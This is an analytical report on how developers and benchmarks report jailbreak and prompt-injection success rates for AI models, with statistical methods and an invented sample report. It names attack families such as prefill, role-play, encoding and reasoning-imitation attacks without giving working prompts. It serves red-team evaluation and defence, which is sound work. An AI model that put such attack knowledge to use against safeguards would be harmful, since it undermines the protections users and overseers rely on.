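A single aggregate rate would have hidden this. Pooling attempts made with safeguards on gives about 1.1% for Mythos 5 and 2.6% for Opus 4.8, so Mythos 5 looks more than twice as safe. Coding makes up about two-thirds of those attempts and browsing about a tenth, because Shade gets 200 attempts per scenario and the red-teamers get ten. If each surface counts equally, the rates are almost the same, at 2.5% for Mythos 5 and 2.6% for Opus 4.8.

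The safeguard columns help explain the browser result. Without safeguards, the two models are about level, and the difference between 71 and 81 scenarios could easily be chance. The safeguards stop about 98% of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 4.8, but only 78% of those that would have worked on Mythos 5. Anthropic could therefore fix the problem by improving the safeguards, without retraining the model.

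It did so before publishing the card. With updated safeguards, no attack succeeded against Mythos 5 in the 129 scenarios, and one succeeded against Opus 4.8. Anthropic planned to add the new safeguards to its products. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is good evidence that attackers would break fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios with the same attacks. It is weaker evidence about attackers who know the new safeguards, because Anthropic developed those safeguards in response to the earlier results. Unless the red-teamers then revised their attacks, the last test used older attacks against a new defence, which is the problem Anthropic warned about with static sets.

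Counting attempts and counting scenarios can also make a safeguard look different. In the coding test, safeguards reduced the successful attempts on Mythos 5 from about 36 to 33 out of 8,000, but raised the number of scenarios with at least one success from eight to 11, so the scenario count alone would have made the safeguards look harmful. Anthropic explains that a few scenarios went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and that the increase is well within what chance would produce.

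For Opus 4.8 without safeguards, turning on extended thinking lowered the attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. A report that leaves out the reasoning setting could therefore be misleading even if it gives coding and browser results separately.

None of these splits is by attack family, so the success rates don't show whether Shade's attacks use many mechanisms or mostly one. In a summary of its alignment tests, the card does report that Mythos 5 is somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to prefill attacks, in which someone else writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it.

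### From one Claude release to the next

Comparing models within the card is fairly safe because Anthropic retests older models alongside the new one, but comparing results across cards is riskier. VentureBeat's figure for Opus 4.6 in coding was 0%, while the later card gives 7.03% for the newer Opus 4.8. A stronger attacker is a more likely explanation for the increase than Claude becoming easier to hijack, since Anthropic optimises Shade on the test scenarios against earlier models and then uses it on the latest ones.

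This method also makes Sonnet 4.6, one of the older models, look worse, because it was among the models Shade practised on. Anthropic therefore warns that Sonnet 4.6's coding results are not directly comparable with those of the other models. The attacks used on Mythos 5 were developed against other models, and an attacker who could practise on Mythos 5 itself would probably succeed more often.

In computer use, the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 matches 11 scenarios out of 14, and the current test also has 14 scenarios. Attackers succeeded in seven of them against Opus 4.8 and four against Mythos 5. Those two results are directly comparable, although Anthropic advises caution about small differences in a test this size. The Opus 4.6 result may not be comparable with them, because Anthropic confirms that it used the same attacker in its cards for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but doesn't mention the card for Opus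 4.6.

The browser test changes most often. Anthropic introduced it with Opus 4.5 and has replaced it several times with versions that use harder environments and stronger attacks, because newer models had become resistant to the old attacks. This keeps the test informative about current threats, but the same 6% attack success rate on two successive versions would mean that the model had improved. Running a few of the old attacks alongside the new ones would give readers both a trend and a current figure.

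### OpenAI's results by type of test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) divides its results mainly by the attacker's position and ability to adapt. It has two jailbreak tests. One uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and the other uses attackers who respond to the model's answers over several turns. The card also separates prompt injection results into direct and indirect attacks.

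OpenAI reports high refusal rates on the fixed set for Astra and lower ones for GPT-5.5 and the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap probably overstates the improvement, because attacker models wrote the set's prompts to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects the earlier models to score lower.

In an extreme case, this effect can make one of two equally safe models look ten times as safe as the other. Suppose each model falls to 10% of a large pool of attacks, and success against one doesn't predict success against the other. In a test built only from attacks that broke the older model, attacks would succeed 100% of the time against that model and 10% of the time against the newer one. The gap would exist only because the attacks were selected against the older model and not the newer one.

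OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. This was a useful precaution because Astra would do much worse on that half if it resisted only the attackers it had trained against. Separate refusal rates for the two halves would be close to a comparison between disclosed and undisclosed attacks, and OpenAI could publish them without revealing any prompts.

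In the multi-turn test, a model counts as safe only if it resists every attempt the attacker makes, and OpenAI plots the result against the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) used a similar test and described its results as "directional rather than definitive" because OpenAI was still changing the evaluation. It also warned that results vary more when attackers have many attempts, since a single mistake by the model or the judge then counts as a failure.

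Both cards test jailbreaks on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that users encounter. This is a sensible way to measure whether safety training worked, but readers need the rate with those safeguards on to know how often a jailbreak would succeed in ChatGPT. To see how much the safeguards contribute, they need both rates, as in Anthropic's tables.

### Three tests of prompt injection on GPT-5.6

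OpenAI first published two prompt-injection tests for the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. One uses known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and the other uses stronger attacks on web search and function-calling. In August it added a test with GPT-Red, an attacker model that was trained by repeatedly attacking models that defend themselves.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the figures from the August update. Converting all three sets of results for indirect attacks into attack success rates gives this table:

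| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Search and function-calling | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-Red | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |

Luna is the most vulnerable of the three models in the search test and the least vulnerable in the GPT-Red test. Some of these gaps may be too small to matter, but a developer who looked at only one of these tests could conclude that Luna is either more or less vulnerable than Sol, depending on the test. A developer who saw only the connector results would conclude that all three models were almost immune.

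TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time, so indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often. An average of the two rates would depend heavily on the mix of attacks. If 90% are direct, as they might be for a simple chatbot, the aggregate is about 0.4%. If 90% are indirect, as they might be for an agent that reads email, it is about 3.4%. TechRepublic cautions that these rates describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

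GPT-Red has produced one result for a specific technique, an attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two numbers could form one row in a table of attack families, with a column for each model. They show that OpenAI has made progress against a known technique and can measure a single technique across releases. Other rows would show whether newer techniques have replaced it.

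### How much safer GPT-6 Astra is

Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol on every prompt injection measure that OpenAI reports, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. In OpenAI's GPT-Red test, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction. In an outside test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra, about a threefold reduction.

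The number of attempts explains little of this difference. If attempts were independent, Gray Swan's results would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, which is still only a 3.5-fold reduction.

A more likely explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, using the same GPT-Red approach that its internal test uses, while Gray Swan's attacks came from elsewhere. The two tests also use different scenarios, so training may not explain the whole difference. For a company worried about ordinary attackers, Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to how much Astra has improved.

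Gray Swan's test is also unusual in using attacks with known dates. Its 1,810 attacks came from arenas held in early 2026, up to April. Both models came out later, Sol in July and Astra in September. OpenAI could in principle have prepared both for these attacks, and had two more months to prepare Astra, so the result doesn't show how either model would do against attacks that appeared after its release. Gray Swan could test this by running attacks from an autumn arena on both models.

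The test combines three surfaces (coding, computer use and tool use) and gives equal weight to each behaviour that the attackers try to cause, so a surface with more behaviours counts for more in the total. If Astra were weak on one surface, as Mythos 5 was in browsers, the combined 8.5% would not show it.

OpenAI also describes testing Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and running new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers. These two sets of results would be the main columns of a table organized by attack period. Publishing a success rate for each would show whether old weaknesses had stayed fixed and how well the model resisted new attacks.

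### When OpenAI changes its tests

In the Astra card, OpenAI dropped the connector test and the search and function-calling test because recent models had saturated them. The three GPT-5.6 models had clearly saturated the connector test, with scores between 99.9% and 100%, but two months before the Astra card they still failed between 5% and 10% of the search attacks. Astra may well have resisted nearly all of those attacks, which would justify retiring the test, but publishing its score would have shown how much it had improved.

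The search test had been one of OpenAI's more useful series because readers could follow steady improvement across several models on one kind of attack. OpenAI's July card gave scores of 42.3% for GPT-5.1, 56.8% for GPT-5.2, 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no score for GPT-5.5. The new GPT-Red series starts again with only two flagship models.

Model names can also make comparison harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update, introduced a second version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while the July version stayed in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI tells the two apart by month. It also ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting used in the product. The card's only injection figure is for connectors, where the new Sol scored 100% and the three earlier models scored between 99.8% and 100%. With scores this high, the test can reveal a serious decline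 but can't show further progress.

The range of tests also varies between cards. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has a heading for multi-turn jailbreaks but none for the fixed set. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays a blog's analysis of OpenAI's results, which gives indirect injection scores of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. If these third-hand figures are right and the test didn't change, then since the GPT-5.6 generation the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 2.87% for Sol and rose from 2.94% to 4.20% for Luna. Neither of these cheaper models would have improved nearly as much as Astra.

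A later release shows that jailbreak resistance can also decline. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November and covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI states in the card's opening summary that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. This disclosure is helpful, but the decline has at least two possible explanations, which call for different fixes. The models may have become weaker against attacks that GPT-6 Astra had resisted, or OpenAI's attackers may have found something new. Separate success rates for old and new attacks would distinguish between them.

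Making a model refuse more high-risk requests can lower the attack success rate without making the model better at recognising disguised requests. A system card should therefore report how often the model refuses legitimate requests alongside its jailbreak results, preferably for the same subjects. OpenAI measured such refusals for GPT-6 Astra and found that it handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones.

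### The formats side by side

The table compares two independent benchmarks, Gray Swan's agent benchmark as Anthropic reports it, and one card from each developer.

| Question | MLCommons v1.0 | FAR.AI leaderboard | Gray Swan agent benchmark | Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by attack family? | Yes, by category | No, by area of harm | No | No | No, by type of test |
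| Split by surface? | No, chat only | No | No, tool use only | Yes | No, Gray Swan's test pools three |
| Split by number of attempts? | No | Only in the cost model | Yes: 1, 10 and 100 | Yes, by attempt and by scenario | In some tests |
| Split by safeguard setting? | No | No | No | Yes | No, the setting differs between tests |
| Weights stated? | Equal for each attack | Equal for each core strategy | No | Equal attempts for each scenario | In some tests |
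| Attacks dated? | No | Only the month of testing | No | No | Only in Gray Swan's test |
| Comparable with the last release? | No, systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed | Yes, if both models take the same test | Yes, but scores are near the maximum | Yes, within the card | Yes, within the card, except for dropped tests |

Two developers' results may not be comparable even when their entries in this table look similar. Anthropic's 4.8% for Mythos 5 and OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra both come from Gray Swan tests of indirect injection over repeated attempts. But Mythos 5 faced 100 attempts in 19 tool-use scenarios, while Astra faced 15 attempts per scenario in a different set that also included coding and computer use, so the figures can't show which model is safer. Running both models on the same set would settle this more easily than any change to the cards' format.

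No column weights attacks by how often people use them, but OpenAI has a method that could supply such weights. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, had Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results with an automated system. From the labels, it forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the forecasts typically differed from the real rates by a factor of about 1.2.

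Few of those conversations are likely to have been attacks, so the forecast is a poor measure of jailbreak resistance. The method would be more useful if applied only to conversations that contain attacks. OpenAI could sort these by attack family, measure the new model's rate for each family, and weight the rates by how often each family appears. The result would still have the weaknesses of any weighting based on a developer's logs.

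### What official rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to carry out and document adversarial testing. Their technical documentation must describe how they tested the model and include the criteria, metrics and results. Developers must give it to the EU's AI Office on request, but the Act doesn't require them to publish it.

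The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to test whether their safeguards withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. They also agree to assess how the safeguards' effectiveness might change over time, which is hard to do without testing attacks from different periods. They send the AI Office a detailed report on each model, but publish a version only where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public version can be a summary with high-level results, and developers can remove details that would weaken their safeguards.

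California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety.

None of these rules prescribes a format for attack success rates. A developer can comply with a single aggregate rate, a table by surface or a table by family, and can change the format for the next model. The AI Office is best placed to ask for more detail, because it could request rates by family and period in the confidential report without requiring the developer to publish them.

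## The costs of reporting by family and period

If the AI Office asked for success rates by family and period, developers could reasonably object that most cells would contain too few attempts to be informative, that the table could help attackers, that it would give developers more flattering numbers to pick from, and that buyers would still want one figure. Careful design can address much of each objection.

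### Too few attempts in each cell

MLCommons has 24 base requests for each area of harm, so a cell for one attack on one system in one area would contain 24 attempts. Suppose none of them succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^24, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 11.7%

The result therefore rules out only rates above 11.7%, with 95% confidence. The system might stop every such attack, or it might fail more than one time in ten.

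Comparing two systems takes far more data. Testers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, each system needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 435. A table with eight families and five periods has 40 cells, so it would need about 17,400 attempts on each system. Lower rates are harder still. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that telling 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,670 attempts per system.

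Testers often reuse the same base requests, which adds less information than the number of attempts suggests. A request that resists one attack will often resist the next. Kaur gives the standard correction:

effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of attempts per request, and ρ measures how alike the results on one request are, from 0 (no more alike than results on different requests) to 1 (identical). MLCommons ran 11 scored attacks on its 24 requests in each area, or 264 attempts per system. If ρ is 0.3, those attempts provide only as much information as 66 independent ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. Treating the 400 runs as independent made the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation in an estimate, 2.9 times too small.

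Reusing requests does help when comparing two systems, because both face the same easy and hard ones. If every request that breaks the safer system also breaks the other, about 155 requests per cell are enough to tell a 5% success rate from a 10% one. If success on one system is independent of success on the other, the number goes back up to about 435.

Publishing only the aggregate rate would give a precise estimate of the average but leave the rate in each cell as uncertain as before. Suppose all 40 cells have 24 attempts and none of the 960 succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the aggregate rate is below 0.31% with 95% confidence. But a system that fails 10% of the time in one cell and never in the others has an aggregate rate of 0.25%, which is consistent with that result.

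### Borrowing data from other cells

Statisticians have a partial remedy for thin cells. A hierarchical model treats the true rates of the cells as draws from a common distribution, and uses all the data to estimate how widely they vary. Its estimate for each cell is a compromise between the cell's own rate and the average of all cells, which is called partial pooling. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, give the weight on the cell's own rate as

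weight = σ² / (σ² + d)

where σ² is the variance of the true rates between cells and d is the variance that chance alone would cause in the cell's measured rate.

As an invented example, suppose testers make 24 attempts with each of four families, and 0, 1, 2 and 5 of them succeed. A simple version of the calculation has four steps:

1. The average rate is 8 successes in 96 attempts, or 8.3%.
2. With a true rate of 8.3% and 24 attempts, chance alone gives a variance of 0.083 × 0.917 / 24 = 0.00318.
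3. The four measured rates have a variance of 0.00810. Subtracting 0.00318 leaves 0.00492 for real differences between families, so the true rates typically lie about seven points from the average.
4. Each family's own rate gets a weight of 0.00492 / 0.00810, or 0.61, and the average gets the remaining 0.39.

| Attack family | Successes | Own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 0 of 24 | 0.0% | 3.3% |
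| Wrappers | 1 of 24 | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Role-play | 2 of 24 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Persuasion | 5 of 24 | 20.8% | 15.9% |

The extreme rates move most, which is sensible because an extreme result in a small sample is usually partly luck. With only four families, σ² is very uncertain, and a full Bayesian model would widen the intervals to allow for that. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends such models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a beta-binomial version, which works directly with counts and so handles cells with no successes better.

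The model assumes that the cells are similar enough for results in one to help estimate the others. A new attack family is the most likely to break this assumption, and it is also likely to have the fewest attempts. Suppose three of six attempts with a fifth family succeed. With the same average and spread as before, the family's own rate of 50% gets a weight of only 0.28, and the pooled estimate is 20%. If the true rate is 50%, the pooled estimate obscures the most important result in the table. Even 12 successes in 24 attempts would give an estimate of only 34%.

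Pooling may also help less than expected. Kawano and colleagues tested it on an ordinary benchmark with 34 types of task and about 27 scored answers per type, close to the cell size here. Separate estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and pooling alone barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when the statistical model also used how hard each question had been for earlier AI models and how the task types were grouped. Jailbreak testers could similarly use each attack's record against earlier systems, except for new attacks, which have no such record.

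A hierarchical model can produce an estimate for a comparison that nobody properly tested. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns that the model's assumptions can supply an estimate but not the missing evidence. Testers should therefore leave cells without data blank and report the raw counts beside any pooled estimates. They can also merge small cells or test fewer cells, which is less elegant but easier to check.

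### What a table tells attackers

If a table showed that one system fails mainly against role-play, attackers would know where to start. How much this helps them depends on how detailed the table is. An attacker trying eight broad categories in random order would, on average, find the one the system handles worst on the fourth or fifth try, so a table of those categories would save only three or four failures. A ranking of exact combinations from FAR.AI's more than 10⁸ variants could save an enormous search. For this reason, Timm and colleagues number the building blocks instead of naming them in a chart comparing their individual effects.

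Maple and colleagues set out a stricter policy for the MLCommons benchmark. MLCommons publishes an overall grade and Resilience Gap for each system. It publishes results by attack category and by area of harm only as averages over all eight systems, so readers can see that role-play works well in general but not which system it works best on. It withholds the attacks' identities, the rewritten prompts and the code. Withholding them prevents misuse and stops developers from training on the test.

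MLCommons treats every disclosure as irreversible and judges it by the worst realistic harm. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages over all systems. For child sexual exploitation, experts advised that results for each system would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future.

However, MLCommons's immediate reason for withholding each system's category results is accuracy. It will publish them only with margins of error, and the current judge makes too many mistakes for those margins to be meaningful. Part of the disclosure problem therefore comes from thin data, and better measurement would reduce it.

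Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Chouldechova and colleagues could dispute the 160 requests in the 2024 comparison only because the requests were public. MLCommons limits its full records to authorised auditors and researchers, and the access it has described so far includes a review of the attack code by one of its own member organisations. A review by someone with no stake in the benchmark would be more convincing.

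The usual compromise in computer security has long been to report a flaw privately to the software's maker, allow a fixed period for a repair, often 90 days, and then publish. Timm and colleagues did something similar by sending developers an unredacted report before releasing a redacted one. Governments, safety institutes and established security researchers can request the full version. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), also recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers, with openness as the default.

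The comparison with software has limits. Maple and colleagues point out that a benchmark publicly compares systems, whereas a vulnerability report describes a single defect. A software patch usually closes the flaw, but a developer may block one wording of a jailbreak without blocking the mechanism behind it. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and all eight systems in the MLCommons benchmark are downloadable.

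Reporting by period makes a staged release easier. Testers could publish broad family rates for new attacks immediately, give developers the details privately, and release a finer breakdown after developers have had time to respond. For the most dangerous subjects, and for models that nobody can patch, some details would have to stay private indefinitely, and outsiders would have to trust the auditors.

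### More cells to choose from

Suppose a system's true success rate is 10% in all 40 cells, and each cell has 24 attempts. The chance that a given cell has no successes is 0.9^24, or 8%, so about three cells will show zero by luck. The developer could truthfully announce that no attack in those cells succeeded.

Honest readers can also mistake chance differences for real ones. If two systems are equally safe and a tester compares them in 40 independent cells, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tester will see two false alarms on average and has an 87% chance of seeing at least one.

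The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The threshold for each cell becomes 0.125%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole table at or below 5%. But telling 5% from 10% then takes about 920 attempts per cell instead of about 435, which makes the thin-data problem worse.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences a tester reports. The tester ranks the cells from smallest to largest p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the systems were equally safe. With 40 cells, the tester finds the last rank k whose p-value is at most 5% × k/40 and reports every cell up to that rank. If the three smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% and the others are all above 5%, the tester reports three differences with this method and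 one with Bonferroni's. The Benjamini–Hochberg method suits a developer deciding which cells to retest, since a false alarm leads only to another test. A regulator about to penalise a company should prefer Bonferroni's.

Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no separate correction because it estimates all the rates together. Partial pooling pulls cells with rates that are high or low by chance towards the average, but how well this works depends on the model's assumptions. It also can't prevent a developer from redefining the attack families after seeing the results.

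The remedy is to fix a plan before the test. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, the sampling method, the smallest difference the test should detect, and the decision rules. For a jailbreak table, the plan should also fix the attack families, the periods, the headline weights and the judge. An attack that fits no family can go in a separate row until the next revision.

The plan also needs a stopping rule, because a tester who keeps adding attempts until a cell looks good will usually succeed. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes adding attempts until each interval reaches a width chosen in advance, so the decision to stop doesn't depend on whether the result is welcome. Testers can commit to attacks while keeping them secret by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of prompts. An auditor can later use the hash to confirm that nobody changed the prompts.

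A developer could still report selectively under a registered plan. It could test privately, learn which attack families its system handles well and then register a plan that emphasises them. It could also test five versions of a model and publish only the best result. Both would be much harder if outside testers chose the attacks and published every registered test.

### One figure or a pass mark

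A hospital choosing between two assistants, or a regulator deciding whether to allow one, has to make a decision from the table. If the report doesn't summarize the table, readers will do it themselves, perhaps by averaging whatever cells they see. A report can instead open with a sentence that gives one overall rate, calculated with stated weights, and the worst cell, then put the full table below.

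MLCommons gives each system one of five grades, which a buyer can read at a glance. Four of the grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system. The top grade, Excellent, requires an unsafe-response rate of 0.1% or less. But by Kaur's calculation, ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes, and MLCommons has only 264 base requests.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard works more like a pass mark based on the worst case. It requires that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably gets dangerous help from the model. Timm and colleagues say that a system may meet the standard and still be insecure, but that a system which fails it lacks defences that other developers already use. This is a sensible use of a single threshold, because failing is much more informative than passing.

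Thresholds are least reliable for results close to them. FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of requests, or 54 of 72. An attack with a true success rate of 70% would still reach that mark about a fifth of the time. Luettgau and colleagues make a similar point about a danger threshold of 25%, noting that a score of 24.9% is hardly more reassuring than one of 25.1%.

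A fairer rule has three outcomes. The system passes if the whole interval is below the mark, fails if the whole interval is above it, and otherwise needs more testing. A pass is possible only with enough data. If the mark is 10%, a cell with 24 attempts can't pass even with no successes, because the upper bound is 11.7%. It would need at least 29 attempts.

Even with 100 attempts per cell, the upper bound stays below 10% only if four or fewer succeed. A system with a true success rate of 5% would exceed four successes 56% of the time. If all 40 cells had to pass, such a system would almost certainly fail at least one. Regulators should therefore apply pass marks only to a few large cells that they name in advance. They can use the rest of the table to decide what to test next.

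### A sample report

Testers have no agreed international format to copy. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI evaluators, leaves adversarial testing out of its best-practice document. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. The example report below would fit on a page. The assistant, Harbour 3, and all the figures are invented.

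| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Harbour 3 with its standard filters, last updated 30 June 2026 |
| Headline | Core attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time (4.8–8.2%), compared with 10.8% (8.7–12.8%) on Harbour 2 |
| Worst cell | New adaptive attacks: 32% (21–44%) in a retest on 60 fresh requests |
| New attacks overall | 13.8% (9.7–17.8%) |
| Weights | One quarter for each family |
| Core set | Four attacks per family, all public by 31 December 2025 and unchanged since the last report |
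| New set | Three attacks per family, first seen between 1 July and 31 October 2026 |
| Dates | Plan registered 2 November 2026; both systems tested 9–20 November |
| Attempts | A different request each time; the same core requests for both systems; up to 20 revisions per adaptive attempt |
| Adaptive attacks | Dated by procedure; the core set uses a 2025 attacking model and the new set a 2026 one |
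| Judge | Automated; people confirmed every success and found 6 missed successes in 400 other responses |
| Control | On an older model without filters, every family succeeded at least 30% of the time in both sets |
| Harmless requests refused | 15 of 500 (3.0%), compared with 13 of 500 (2.6%) for Harbour 2 |
| Access | Prompts withheld; full records open to accredited reviewers |

| Attack family | Core set, Harbour 2 | Core set, Harbour 3 | New set, Harbour 3 |
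|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 6 of 200 (3.0%) | 2 of 200 (1.0%; 0.3–3.6%) | 0 of 60 (0.0%; 0.0–6.0%) |
| Role-play | 22 of 200 (11.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%; 2.0–7.7%) | 9 of 60 (15.0%; 8.1–26.1%) |
| Wrappers | 14 of 200 (7.0%) | 12 of 200 (6.0%; 3.5–10.2%) | 3 of 60 (5.0%; 1.7–13.7%) |
| Adaptive | 44 of 200 (22.0%) | 30 of 200 (15.0%; 10.7–20.6%) | 21 of 60 (35.0%; 24.2–47.6%) |

The ranges are 95% intervals, which cover chance variation between requests but not judge errors or the choice of attacks within a family. They also can't make unlike rates comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues stress, so the dates, settings and control matter as much as the ranges. The control follows Kaur's advice to try the attacks on a model known to be vulnerable. Without it, the zero for new encoding attacks could simply mean that the testers had built them badly.

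The tests take about 3,000 attempts, including those on Harbour 2 and the control. That number is manageable because the new system has eight cells instead of 40, but the results are somewhat less precise. With 200 attempts per cell, a simple comparison that ignores the matched requests would miss a real fall from 10% to 5% about half the time. All four core rates fell, but after a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons, only the fall for role-play is larger than chance would readily explain.

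The comparison between old and new attacks is also most useful for role-play. Harbour 3 resists the old role-play attacks much better than Harbour 2 did, but the new ones succeed against it 15% of the time. The developer may have blocked familiar prompts without fixing the underlying weakness, or the new attacks may be stronger. Running the new set on Harbour 2 would help distinguish these explanations, but it would take 240 more attempts. If the new role-play attacks also succeed about 15% of the time on Harbour 2, the developer's work on the old attacks probably did not carry over to the new ones.
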